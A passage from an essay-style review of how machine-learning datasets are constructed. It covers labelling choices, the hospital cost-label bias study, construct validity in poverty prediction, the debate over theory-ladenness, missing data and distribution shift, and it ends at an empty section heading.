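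Somebody must then choose the variables. Nguyen gives the example of the "hide", a historical unit of land defined as the amount needed to support an average family. To assess one, a person had to know how fertile the soil was, how many fish were in the river and what a drought would do to both. An acre is only an area, so a stranger can check it, and societies tended to switch to acres as their governments became more centralised. Suppose two farms each cover 100 acres, but half of one is bog. No program could learn from a column of acres which farm will feed more people. A column of hides would distinguish them, but officials in a distant capital could not easily check the figures.

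Nguyen thinks that all large-scale data involve this trade. Many people have to be able to collect the data and add them together, so standard forms omit whatever makes sense only to someone who was there. A student learns far more from his written comments on an essay than from a grade, but a dean cannot average a thousand comments. Language models have since made it much easier to go through a thousand comments, but they still can't recover an unrecorded classroom conversation that a comment refers to.

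Categories also discard information. The version of the International Classification of Diseases that Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied had separate codes for falls from a chair, a wheelchair, a bed, a commode and playground equipment. Among outdoor falls, those from cliffs had their own code, but those from trees, haystacks and embankments all went under "other". Someone with a million of these death records could compare falls from beds and chairs, but not falls from trees and haystacks. Researchers can easily merge categories later but often cannot split them. The researchers who regrouped the Martian terrain could do so because they had the finer labels. Nobody can separate the doubtful mushrooms from the poisonous ones without going back to the field guide.

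### Whose answer counts?

The next decision is who supplies the right answers. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries labelled ImageNet. They said whether each picture showed a given thing, and the makers kept a picture if enough workers agreed. As Högberg and colleagues point out, this assumes that people from very different backgrounds understand the categories in the same way.

Voting works well against careless mistakes. If three labellers are each right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right with probability

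$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

It does not help against a mistake that they all share, just as comparing thermometers cannot reveal a fault in their common calibration.

Sometimes labellers disagree without anyone being careless. Suppose that 60 percent of people find a certain kind of remark rude. If a large panel votes on each remark, all of them will get the label "rude", and a program that always answers "rude" will be right every time. If one randomly chosen person labels each remark, the same program will be right only about 60 percent of the time, and no other program can do better on average. So the way people settle disagreements can change the same program's score from 60 to 100 percent. Barbara Plank argued in 2022 that researchers should keep the disagreement as information instead of removing it by majority vote. A program could then learn that opinion on such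 remarks is split 60 to 40.

Experts such as radiologists also disagree over whether a scan shows a tumour, and one radiologist may give different answers about the same scan on different days. For a language model, the "right answer" may be only the reply that somebody preferred. OpenAI's researchers employed 40 contractors to help train a version of GPT-3 on such preferences, and warned that the contractors were "clearly not representative" of everyone the model would affect. If the contractors had preferred blunter replies, the model would presumably have been blunter.

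### Cleaning and splitting

In the 1990s the makers of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shrank its images from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 because computers were limited. Researchers have since trained thousands of programs that accept only the smaller size, so anyone who scans a digit today must shrink it before these programs can read it.

Cleaning can also make a problem look easier than it is. Högberg and colleagues mention publicly available MRI scans that somebody had already processed without documenting the steps. A model's performance fell by 47 percent when researchers applied it to newly collected scans. Removing doubtful cases has a similar effect. Suppose a program is right about 95 percent of clear pictures and 50 percent of doubtful ones, and a tenth of all pictures are doubtful. Its accuracy is

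$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.905$$

If the makers remove every picture that the labellers disagreed about, the score rises to 95 percent, but the program will still be given just as many doubtful pictures when people use it.

Finally, somebody decides which records to keep back as the test set. If a dataset has five scans from each of 1,000 patients and its makers set aside a random fifth of the scans, most patients will have scans in both the training and the test set, and the program may do well partly by recognising individuals. Keeping all of each patient's scans in the same set tests whether the program works for new patients. Setting aside all the scans from one hospital tests whether it also works with other scanners and staff, and will often give a lower score. All three scores could be correct, but they measure different things, and none of them would reveal a mistake that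 runs through all the labels.

### Is every ground truth a construction?

Remote-sensing researchers used the term "ground truth" from the 1960s, and one of its definitions in that field is information measured directly at ground level instead of interpreted from a distance. Högberg and colleagues think the term now misleads machine-learning researchers because it makes labels sound like facts that someone merely collected. Their argument that people construct every ground truth covers all the decisions above and even instrument readings, since someone has to choose a sensor, place it and decide how often to read it. They prefer to say that people "construct" sense from data rather than "make" sense of them, because the second phrase suggests that a truth was already there to be identified.

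The paper is right that people could have produced different labels, and the MRI scans show that this matters. But the things the labels describe need not be human constructions too. The paper itself concedes that some "genuinely fresh" Martian craters are probably labelled "not fresh", which makes sense only if there is a fact about when a crater formed, whatever anyone wrote down. Whether a remark is rude, however, may depend only on what people think of it. "Every ground truth is a human construction" is true of both sets of labels, but it hides the fact that the crater labels can be wrong in a way that the rudeness labels perhaps cannot.

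Högberg and colleagues agree that more data, or more varied data, might improve performance, but deny that it could remove the element of choice. If a million more mushrooms were labelled by the same rule, the doubtful ones would still be labelled "poisonous". Their most useful suggestion is to build several ground truths for one problem and compare the results. Researchers could label the doubtful mushrooms in three different ways and see whether the same program performed best each time. If it did, they could stop worrying about that decision, and if it didn't, they would know that their conclusion depended on it. This takes more resources, as they admit, but it lets researchers measure how much a particular choice matters rather than only warn that data are constructed.

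### Good predictions of the wrong thing

All the ground truths in such a comparison could still miss what people care about. A measure has *construct validity* if it captures the property it is meant to capture, which is different from giving consistent results. Nguyen's example is the legal blood alcohol limit of 0.08 percent for drivers. Anybody with a breathalyser can apply it, and different police officers will get about the same reading. But the limit is an imperfect measure of impairment, because some people are unfit to drive below it and others become unfit only above it. To check a measure's validity, researchers need some theory of the property. For example, if impairment slows people's reactions, a good measure of impairment should go up as reactions get slower.

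The philosopher Alexander Mussgnug argues that machine-learning researchers avoid this question when they describe a measurement as a prediction. His main example is poverty. Governments and aid agencies need to know where people are poor, but in some regions the household surveys are more than ten years apart, so researchers have trained programs to estimate poverty from satellite images or phone records. They call this "predicting poverty", but the program estimates the figure a survey would have given and doesn't forecast anything.

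In 2015 Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues trained a program to predict a wealth index in Rwanda from the records of a phone company that had almost no competitors. The index was based on eight questions in a phone survey. Five were about owning a refrigerator, radio, television, bicycle or motor scooter, and the others were about electricity, household size and the number of children. The index was the weighted sum of the answers, with weights chosen to make the sum vary as much as possible between respondents, which statisticians call the first principal component. So the weights came from how the answers varied, not from any account of what it is to be poor. The index would change if a family sold its scooter, but not if the family kept the scooter and skipped meals. Mussgnug says that the researchers did not validate the index or explain how it relates to poverty.

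One could defend this as a division of labour, in which programmers show that they can predict the index and poverty experts decide whether the index is any good. Mussgnug replies that researchers often present the results as estimates of poverty anyway. He also points out that the two steps do not simply add up. Suppose the program's output has a correlation of $r_1$ with the index, and the index has a correlation of $r_2$ with poverty. The correlation between the output and poverty can then be as low as

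$$r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

If the output's correlation with the index and the index's correlation with poverty are both 0.9, the output's correlation with poverty could be as low as 0.62. If both are 0.7, it could be as low as −0.02. The output could then predict the index fairly well, and the index could predict poverty fairly well, even though the output was almost uncorrelated with poverty. This worst case may be rare, but people can rule it out only by checking the output against poverty itself.

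Mussgnug prefers to call such a program a measuring instrument that its makers calibrate against a survey. Someone who calibrates an air thermometer against a mercury one can still use it to measure temperature, not the height of the mercury, and may even discover that the mercury thermometer was wrong. Calling the program an instrument does not make its index valid, but people who believe they are measuring poverty have a reason to ask whether the survey measured it.

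### Sicker patients with lower bills

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. It scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. At the hospital studied, patients scoring above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th.

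The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015 with what happened to their health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The cause was the label. The software was supposed to find people who would need a lot of care, but its makers had trained it to predict the cost of each person's care. This choice was reasonable in some ways, because insurers record costs in detail, sick people usually cost more, and the programmes were partly meant to save money. The software also predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among those with the top 5 percent of scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and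 $34,059 for White patients.

But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. Some may have found it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work. Others may have trusted doctors less, or had doctors who treated them differently. Whatever the reason, a program that predicted costs perfectly would still tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick White one. A test set whose labels were also costs would not have revealed this.

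In one of two estimates of the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. The share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This shows how large the gap was, but no hospital could select patients this way in advance, because the method uses illnesses from the year that the score is meant to predict.

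The other estimate came from software that a hospital could use. The researchers trained new programs on a random two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The program trained on illness was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the program trained on cost. A hospital that only wanted to find expensive patients would have a reason to keep the cost label, so no one could decide from the data alone which label was better.

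Doctors made the final decision about who joined, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with the same scores, 18.3 percent would have been Black. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised the figure to 29.2 percent.

The number of chronic conditions is also a constructed measure. Patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so those who rarely go probably look healthier than they are. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), a later analysis of the same data, accepts that the measure is imperfect. Laboratory results help because a high blood sugar reading does not depend on a doctor's diagnosis, though someone still has to order the test. These results also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same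 score. If diagnoses do understate illness among Black patients, the real gap was larger than the reported one.

The same analysis found that cost misclassified patients enrolled in the programme at a substantially different rate from those who were not. This could be because the programme changes what people spend, for instance by giving them more appointments. If so, records from a hospital that uses the software contain some effects of the software's earlier decisions.

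### After the audit

The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Together they tried a label that combined cost with health. Kolagati and Dige (2021), summarising the results, report that Black patients in the national data originally had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new label cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the same kind of bias in models trained to predict high spending in a nationally representative survey, so the bias was not limited to one hospital or company.

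Obermeyer and others later wrote an *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which advises people to worry about the target and not the inputs. It says that if the target is a biased substitute, the program "will be biased *regardless* of the input variables you include" (quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, 2021). *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) shows that the inputs can matter too. The researchers trained simple and complex models to predict cost, then checked how well each one identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. They concluded that when only a substitute label is available, leaving out some inputs can make the selection both more accurate and fairer. Extra information usually improves a prediction, but here it improves the prediction of cost rather than illness. For example,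 knowing how often someone saw a specialist last year may improve a forecast of their bills while making a well-insured patient look sicker than a neglected one.

When a better label exists, using it is still the more direct remedy. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method for comparing possible labels on a small sample before anyone builds the full system. In this case, the method needed 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of the available data, to identify the less biased label. But someone first has to think of the alternative labels and collect them.

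### Can a learner do without theory?

An engineer could train the cost model without knowing any medicine, but recognizing that it was selecting the wrong patients required some knowledge of illness and access to care. Philosophers disagree about what such cases show. In 2008 Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, published "The End of Theory", subtitled "The Data Deluge Makes the Scientific Method Obsolete". He thought the numbers could "speak for themselves" with enough data and computing power, and scientists would no longer need to start from a hypothesis.

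Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues that learning without theory is impossible. Machine learning is a form of induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, and observations alone, however many, cannot justify a general conclusion. A person needs some concept of a thing even to count two events as instances of it. Andrews cites the no-free-lunch theorems as a formal version of this argument. Andrews therefore uses "theory" very broadly, to include any background knowledge or concept that people use when they pose the problem, gather the data, design and train the model, or judge the results.

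Andrews compares two cases, the first of which is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its designers relied on biology throughout. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and two positions in the chain that tend to change together across related proteins may well touch in the folded shape. The designers arranged the program's data to reveal such pairs. During training, they also penalised shapes that would break the rules of chemical bonding.

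The other case comes from the study of which genes are active in single cells. Biologists often compress measurements of thousands of genes in each cell into a two-dimensional picture, in which clusters of dots are supposed to be meaningful groups of cells. The method has built-in assumptions, for instance about which distances to preserve, that its users have not chosen for the problem. Supporters nevertheless say that it lets them explore data without the bias of existing hypotheses. In 2021 Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tried the method on a shape they already knew. The picture obscured the shape and showed groups that were not in the original.

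In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini reply to an earlier version of Andrews's argument, among others. By "theory" they mean only *domain theory*, the knowledge and vocabulary of the science that will use the model. They claim that building a model is "theory-indifferent", meaning that people may use domain theory but do not have to. For example, an engineer who has trained a network to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans can retrain it to find arthritis in knee scans, adjusting a few settings if the accuracy is poor, without learning anything about knees. Epidemiologists, however, have to decide that people pass from susceptible to infected to recovered before they can write equations for an epidemic, and they need a theory of the disease to decide this.

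Termine and colleagues accept that training data contain theory. Biologists who build a database, for example, file their results under biological terms. They call the effect on the model "theory-infection", because the model inherits the theory without the engineer's having used it. But they treat preparing the data as a separate stage that comes before building the model. The two positions compare as follows:

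| Stage | Andrews | Termine and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | Requires theory | Involves domain theory, but is not part of building the model |
| Designing the model | Requires theory | Can use domain theory, but need not |
| Training the model | Requires theory | Does not require domain theory |
| Using the results | Requires theory | Requires domain theory |

Andrews hardly disagrees with Termine and colleagues about preparing the data or using the results. They disagree about design and training partly because they use the word "theory" differently. A typical image network treats neighbouring pixels as related. Andrews counts this as theory because it is an assumption about what images are like, while Termine and colleagues do not because it is not a theory of brains or knees. The no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner needs some assumption, but not that the assumption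 must come from medicine.

They disagree about whether preparing the data is part of building the model. Termine and colleagues separate the two mainly because different people usually do them, and because researchers train many models on the same dataset. But these reasons only describe how people organise the work. The engineer in their example needs only a new training sample, but somebody who knows about arthritis has to say which knees have it. In the hospital case, the choice of label probably changed who got help more than the engineers' later decisions did.

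Termine and colleagues also specify in a footnote that they mean accuracy on data from the same distribution as the training data. This makes their claim easier to defend but less impressive. By that standard, a model that predicts costs well is a success even if its builders never asked whether sick people were getting care. The claim seems correct for engineers who already have a dataset and a target, but it doesn't cover most of the decisions that went wrong in the hospitals.

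Termine and colleagues think philosophers should now ask whether people *ought* to use domain theory, rather than whether they have to. Andrews's two cases are better evidence about that question, because the biologists produced their pictures without much theory and the pictures were poor. But Andrews chose one famous success and one known failure, so the comparison does not show how often theory helps. Termine and colleagues point to general-purpose models that have done well with little knowledge of any particular field, and to researchers who think domain theory would make models more reliable on data unlike their training data.

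## Missing compared with what?

When a model fails on cases unlike its training data, people often say that the right data were missing. Anyone who says this must have some idea of what the complete data would contain. Unlike a box of flat-pack furniture, a dataset has no parts list to check it against unless somebody writes one.

### Blank cells

Blank cells in a table are the easiest gaps to recognise, because somebody has already decided on the rows and columns. According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), researchers before 1976 commonly assumed that such gaps arose purely by chance. In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin recommended modelling the process that produces the gaps, and asked what the probability of a gap depends on.

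The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains Rubin's scheme with a weighing scale that sometimes gives no reading. Let $Y$ be an object's weight and $X$ the surface under the scale, which somebody always notes. Let $R$ be 1 if the weight is missing and 0 if it is not. If the only trouble is that the batteries run out now and then, the weights are *missing completely at random*:

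$$P(R=1 \mid X, Y) = P(R=1)$$

Perhaps the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, but on any one surface it is equally likely to fail for heavy and light objects. The weights are then *missing at random*, given the surface:

$$P(R=1 \mid X, Y) = P(R=1 \mid X)$$

If heavy objects make the scale fail more often even on the same surface, the weights are *missing not at random*:

$$P(R=1 \mid X, Y) \neq P(R=1 \mid X)$$

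Suppose a stallholder weighs 100 mangoes. Fifty weigh 500 grams each and sit on a soft cloth, and fifty weigh 300 grams each and sit on a hard counter, so the true average is 400. The scale fails for 40 of the fruit on the cloth and 10 of those on the counter. The average of the recorded weights is

$$\frac{10 \times 500 + 40 \times 300}{50} = 340$$

A stallholder who noted the surfaces can correct this. The recorded fruit average 500 grams on the cloth and 300 on the counter, and there were fifty fruit on each surface, so the overall average is 400. Without a note of the surfaces, the stallholder can't make this correction from the same 50 weights. In that table, heavier fruit are more likely to have no recorded weight, so the weights are missing not at random. The fruit, the scale and the blanks are the same in both cases, so whether values are missing at random depends partly on what else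 somebody wrote down.

Rubin's own definition covers a whole table. Let $m$ be the pattern of gaps, and let $y$ and $y^*$ be any two complete tables that agree with every recorded value. The data are missing at random if

$$P(m \mid y) = P(m \mid y^*)$$

*What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of two variables measured on two units, with the results 10, a blank, 4 and 2. The blank is missing at random if this pattern of recorded and missing values was equally likely whatever number belongs in the blank. An analyst can then often ignore the process that caused the gap. But nobody can check this condition from the table, because the check requires the missing number. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses real intensive care records but simulates both the outcomes and the process that decides which outcomes get recorded. The researchers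 could therefore compare each estimate with the true answer, which they would not have known if the gaps were real.

Statisticians have even disagreed about whether data are missing at random in a table with no blanks. Heitjan described a variable that happened to be recorded for everyone, though it might have gone unrecorded for some people, and called the data missing at random. Diggle replied that they were not, because the chance of recording a value depended on the value itself. Seaman and colleagues trace the dispute to two definitions. Heitjan considered only the gaps that had occurred, while Diggle considered all those that could have.

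A blank does not always mean that something is missing. According to the course notes *lecture 1 notes*, Roderick Little and Rubin's textbook roughly defines a missing value as one that would be meaningful for the analysis if somebody had observed it. The notes add that much depends on the word "meaningful". The National Academies' *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) gives an example from AIDS trials, in which doctors repeatedly count a patient's CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. If a patient moves to another town, it makes sense to ask what the next count would have been, but if the patient dies, it is much less clear that any count is missing.

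A variable has to be defined before its values can be missing. A CD4 count can be called missing only after somebody has defined CD4 counts, decided that the trial needs them, and decided for whom and at what times they make sense. Rows also have to be defined before they can be missing. The textbook section treats people left out of a random sample as missing completely at random, which presupposes a list of the people who could have been in it.

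### Gaps that leave no blank

A table with every cell filled can still lack what a learner needs. Its makers may never have sampled some cases, as when a buyer has tasted mangoes from only one supplier. Or they may never have recorded some variable, so the table has no column for it.

Measuring a property badly causes a different problem, because no rows or columns are missing. A mango buyer who has a cold while tasting fills in every label but gets some wrong. Likewise, the hospital records had a cost for every patient, but cost was a poor measure of need.

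People can also discard recorded information during preparation, as the makers of the mushroom dataset did when they merged the doubtful mushrooms with the poisonous ones. Statisticians call the resulting records *coarse data*, a concept that *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (2011) credits to Heitjan and Rubin. A coarse record narrows a value to a set of possibilities. An exact entry leaves one possibility, the merged mushroom label leaves two, and a blank cell leaves them all.

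Each kind of gap needs a different remedy. Unsampled cases need new rows, and an unrecorded variable needs a new column. A bad measurement needs a better instrument or definition. If information was destroyed, going back to the original records may be enough, provided they still exist.

Machine-learning researchers usually describe failures in another way, by what has changed between training and use. If $X$ stands for the inputs and $Y$ for the outcome, the probability of any combination of the two is

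$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

A change in $P(X)$, the distribution of inputs, is called *covariate shift*. It occurs if a stall starts selling softer mangoes but a soft mango is as likely to be good as before. A change in $P(Y \mid X)$, the relation between inputs and outcome, is called *concept shift*. It occurs if the stall switches to a cultivar that is good to eat while still hard.

Failing to sample some cases tends to show up as a shift in the inputs, because kinds of cases that were rare in training appear later. Failing to record a variable or merging categories tends to show up as a shift in the relation between inputs and labels. For example, if a later field guide had fewer mushrooms of unknown edibility, the same features would go with "poisonous" less often. A bad measurement may cause no shift, because the same bad label, such as cost in the hospital case, can appear in both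 training and testing.

### Fever and a factor nobody recorded

Suppose doctors want to predict an illness in patients with a fever. When a certain factor is present, a feverish patient has the illness with probability 0.9, and when it is absent, with probability 0.1. The factor might be recent travel to a place where the illness is common. Nobody records it. It is present in 80 percent of the feverish patients in the training data, so the share of them who have the illness is

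$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

A learner that knows only that a patient has a fever will predict 0.74. The doctors then use it at another clinic, where 20 percent of feverish patients have the factor. The true rate there is

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$$

If the learner has to output yes or no, it will output yes for every feverish patient. It will be right 74 percent of the time in training and 26 percent in use.

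More rows of the same kind do not help. With 100 feverish patients, the learner's estimate will typically miss 0.74 by about 0.04, and with a million by about 0.0004, but 0.74 is too high by 0.48 at the second clinic. A learner trained on rows from the second clinic would learn 0.26, which is correct there but wrong at the first clinic.

Recording the factor solves the problem at both clinics. The learner will predict 0.9 for patients who have the factor and 0.1 for the rest, and its yes-or-no answers will be right 90 percent of the time at each. If the doctors detect the factor with a test that is wrong one time in ten, recording it solves only part of the problem, and the learner's predictions at the second clinic will still be too high by about 0.22.

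The new column also changes how one should describe the failure. The relation between fever and illness differs between the clinics if the column is left out, but is the same at both if it is included. Only the inputs then differ, because fewer patients at the second clinic have the factor. As with the stallholder's note of the surfaces, the classification depends on what people recorded, even though the patients are the same.

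Medical researchers expect such factors. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists genetic changes and features of scans that a dataset may omit, and adds that hospitals differ in their standards of care. An unrecorded factor often affects the inputs as well as the outcome. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, show that both kinds of shift can then occur at once. In one of their simulations, the outcome rose with the input in every setting, but a model trained on the pooled data learned the opposite trend because settings with higher inputs had lower outcomes overall. Adding a variable related to the hidden factor improved the predictions. But they conclude that no finite set of recorded variables can remove the problem entirely, so a dataset complete in this sense may be unattainable.

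In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) report a real case much like the fever example. They trained a program on census records of 20,000 Californians to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, then applied it to people in Puerto Rico. Its accuracy fell by 10.3 percentage points, mostly because the relation between the inputs and income was different there. The relation differed most for educated people in fields such as management, law and teaching. These jobs tend to require good communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish, so the researchers guessed that the program needed an input for how well each person spoke English. Adding it reduced the fall in accuracy to 2.1 points.

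The Census Bureau's survey had asked about English, but the people who prepared the income dataset left the answers out. Liu and colleagues then tried the same variable on South Dakota, where it brought no significant improvement. Proficiency in English was therefore missing from the Californian data for a program to be used in Puerto Rico, but hardly for one to be used in South Dakota.

### Which shift is commoner?

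Liu and colleagues also compared many other pairs of populations, using American census and traffic records and taxi trips in several cities. To divide each fall in accuracy between the two shifts, they used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), which compares the populations on the inputs they share. If a certain kind of person makes up a fraction $p$ of one population and $q$ of the other, that kind gets a weight proportional to

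$$\frac{pq}{p+q}$$

A kind of person found in only one population gets no weight. The weighted populations then have the same mix of inputs, so if a model does worse on one than on the other, the relation between inputs and outcomes must have changed. The method attributes the rest of the fall in performance to the change in inputs.

In 87.2 percent of the 169 pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, a changed relation accounted for over half of the fall (the paper's introduction gives 80 percent). A program that predicted whether taxi trips in New York would take over half an hour lost 16.1 points in Bogotá, entirely because the relation changed. Traffic differs between the cities, so similar trips presumably take different times. But when a program trained on New York's 2010 records predicted who had public health insurance in 2017, the changed relation accounted for only 13 percent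 of a 6.4-point fall. A later version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025), covers 172 pairs, and shifts in the relation are still the most common.

These figures come from tables, mostly from comparisons between places, and the 87.2 percent counts only large falls in accuracy. Images may well be different. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) reports that shifts in the inputs are common in computer vision, because people label different images consistently, while missing variables are a problem in tables. Part of this difference comes from how the labels are made. Someone who labels a photograph "dog" has usually looked only at that photograph, so whatever the label depends on is in the picture. A doctor who diagnoses a patient uses more information than one row of a table contains. If people photographed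 mangoes and labeled the photographs by tasting the fruit, the photographs could also lack something that the labels depend on.

In other settings the relation seems to change less than the inputs. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same social-science experiments. They tried to predict the result at one site from the result at another. Adjusting for differences in the participants' age, gender, education and so on was not enough to do this, so something unrecorded must have differed too. But when they put both shifts on a standard scale, the shift in the relation was often smaller than the shift in the inputs, and they could often use the shift in the inputs to bound it.

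A natural explanation for that result is that the laboratories were trying to copy each other, so many small accidental differences would have affected the recorded and unrecorded variables alike. The researchers warn against applying the result where one study recruits students and another only middle-aged people. It may not apply to the taxi data either, since Bogotá's taxis were not run to copy New York's.

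A smaller study, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), classified four of eight business tasks as having mainly shifts in the inputs and the other four as having both kinds of shift. Its measures are crude. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) uses better ones, but warns that they are approximate and cannot show that a particular shift caused a fall in performance.

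If the old supplier never sold purple mangoes, nobody can tell from the old data how likely a purple one was to be good, so nobody can calculate how much that probability has changed. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition of a shift in the relation between inputs and outcomes fails for this reason when one population contains inputs that never occur in the other. They propose matching inputs in one population with nearby inputs in the other and comparing the outcomes. A purple mango might then be matched with a dark red one. This gives a definite number, but somebody must first decide which mangoes count as near each other.

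### Is there a true distribution?

All these definitions assume that the training cases come from one probability distribution, and that the new cases come from either the same distribution or a different one. Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue in *Which distribution were you sampled from?* that no true distribution generates such data, and that assuming one is especially misleading when the data are about people.

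Höltgen and Williamson argue that even recording everyone would not give us a single true distribution, because the result depends on who "everyone" is. Suppose the task is to predict whether people in the United Kingdom will commit a crime within a year. Someone could count the whole population over 10 years or over 20. If only a few people have a certain combination of attributes, the share of them who commit crimes may differ a lot between the two periods, and neither period gives the true distribution.

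They also imagine a bank that predicts who will fail to repay a loan. Among millions of people, only three have a certain combination of very high income and other favourable attributes, and two of them happen to default, so the probability of default for this combination in the full record is 2/3. It would be foolish to refuse a loan to the next such person on that basis, because richer people generally default less. The bank wants a pattern that works well on average, which a perfect copy of the full record would not give it.

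Höltgen and Williamson explain why new cases can resemble earlier ones without assuming a true distribution, which people often think is needed to explain learning. They replace the distribution with a finite population and count the ways of dividing it into a sample and the rest. If 10 of 20 mangoes are good and we choose 10 to taste, there are 184,756 possible choices, and 82 percent of them include four, five or six good ones. With 200 mangoes, half of them good, over 99 percent of the ways to choose 100 include between 40 and 60 good ones. Counting alone, without probabilities, shows that most samples resemble what is left behind.

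They extend this to learning by adapting a classical theorem. Suppose someone draws $l$ training cases from a population and leaves at least as many behind. Let $h$ be the capacity of the set of rules that the learner may choose from, on a standard measure called the VC dimension. The share of possible draws in which some rule's error on the remaining cases differs from its training error by more than $\epsilon$ is less than

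$$9\,\frac{(2l)^h}{h!}\,e^{-\epsilon^2 l/4}$$

if $l$ is greater than $2/\epsilon$. For the rectangles in the mango example, $h$ is 4. With 20,000 tasted mangoes, the errors differ by more than 0.1 in fewer than one draw in 5,000. With 10,000 the formula gives a number far above 1, which guarantees nothing, though the rule may still do well.

The theorem covers most draws, but the cases people actually have may come from an unusual one. Höltgen and Williamson use a formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng to describe this. Suppose a population has $N$ members, of whom $l$ are in the sample, and score each member 1 if the model gets that case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then

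$$\text{error in sample} - \text{error in population} = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{N-l}{l}}\;\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the sample and being a case the model gets wrong. Suppose a model is wrong about 20 percent of a million patients, so that $\sigma$ is 0.4, and the sample contains 10,000 of them. If $\rho$ is only −0.02, because easy cases are slightly more likely to get into the records, the error in the sample will be about 12 percent. Such a weak correlation is easy to overlook, but it hides two fifths of the model's mistakes.

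"Missing" means something different on each view. If there is a true distribution, something is missing from the data when they represent it badly. In the fever example, 0.74 is exactly right for the distribution that produced the training data, so nothing was missing by that standard. Something is missing only when somebody names a second distribution, that of the patients the model is used on.

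With a finite population, someone has to say at the start who belongs to it, for instance every feverish patient at the two clinics over ten years. The missing cases are the patients in that group whose records the learner does not have, and in principle one could count them. This definition is clearer, and it would have exposed the problem earlier, because all the training patients came from one clinic. But the group includes people who have not fallen ill yet, so its membership is partly a guess. The past also contains all the early cases and none of the late ones, which makes it an unusual sample of the whole period, and people still have to assume that this does not matter much.

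Neither view determines which attributes a dataset should include. Höltgen and Williamson point out that someone's risk of lung cancer, taken as the share of similar people who get it, depends on whether "similar" covers age, sex, country, smoking or diet. If it covers enough attributes, the only similar person left is the one in question. So no full set of attributes would give the correct risk, and a dataset can be incomplete only in the sense that it lacks attributes that would improve predictions for some purpose. Malik (2020) notes in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* that a quantitative analysis can discover things only about the variables that somebody measured, so a learner at the first clinic could have searched its records indefinitely without finding the factor.

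Höltgen and Williamson accept distributions as useful idealisations in very stable settings such as games of chance, and leave open how much further the idea extends. It probably extends quite far. Jin and colleagues assumed that the participants at each site came from a hypothetical larger population that nobody could ever survey, and used that assumption to calculate ranges for the results at other sites. The ranges contained the actual results about as often as they should have. Malik quotes the statistician George Box's remark that "All models are wrong, but some are useful", and Jin's hypothetical populations were useful in this sense.

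The 0.9 in the fever example is the same sort of idealisation. Doctors can rely on it without believing in a true distribution of feverish patients, as long as about nine in ten patients with the factor also have the illness at the next clinic. There is some reason to expect this if the factor helps to cause the illness, and the doctors can check by testing a few dozen patients there.

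## When does more or broader data cure the failure?

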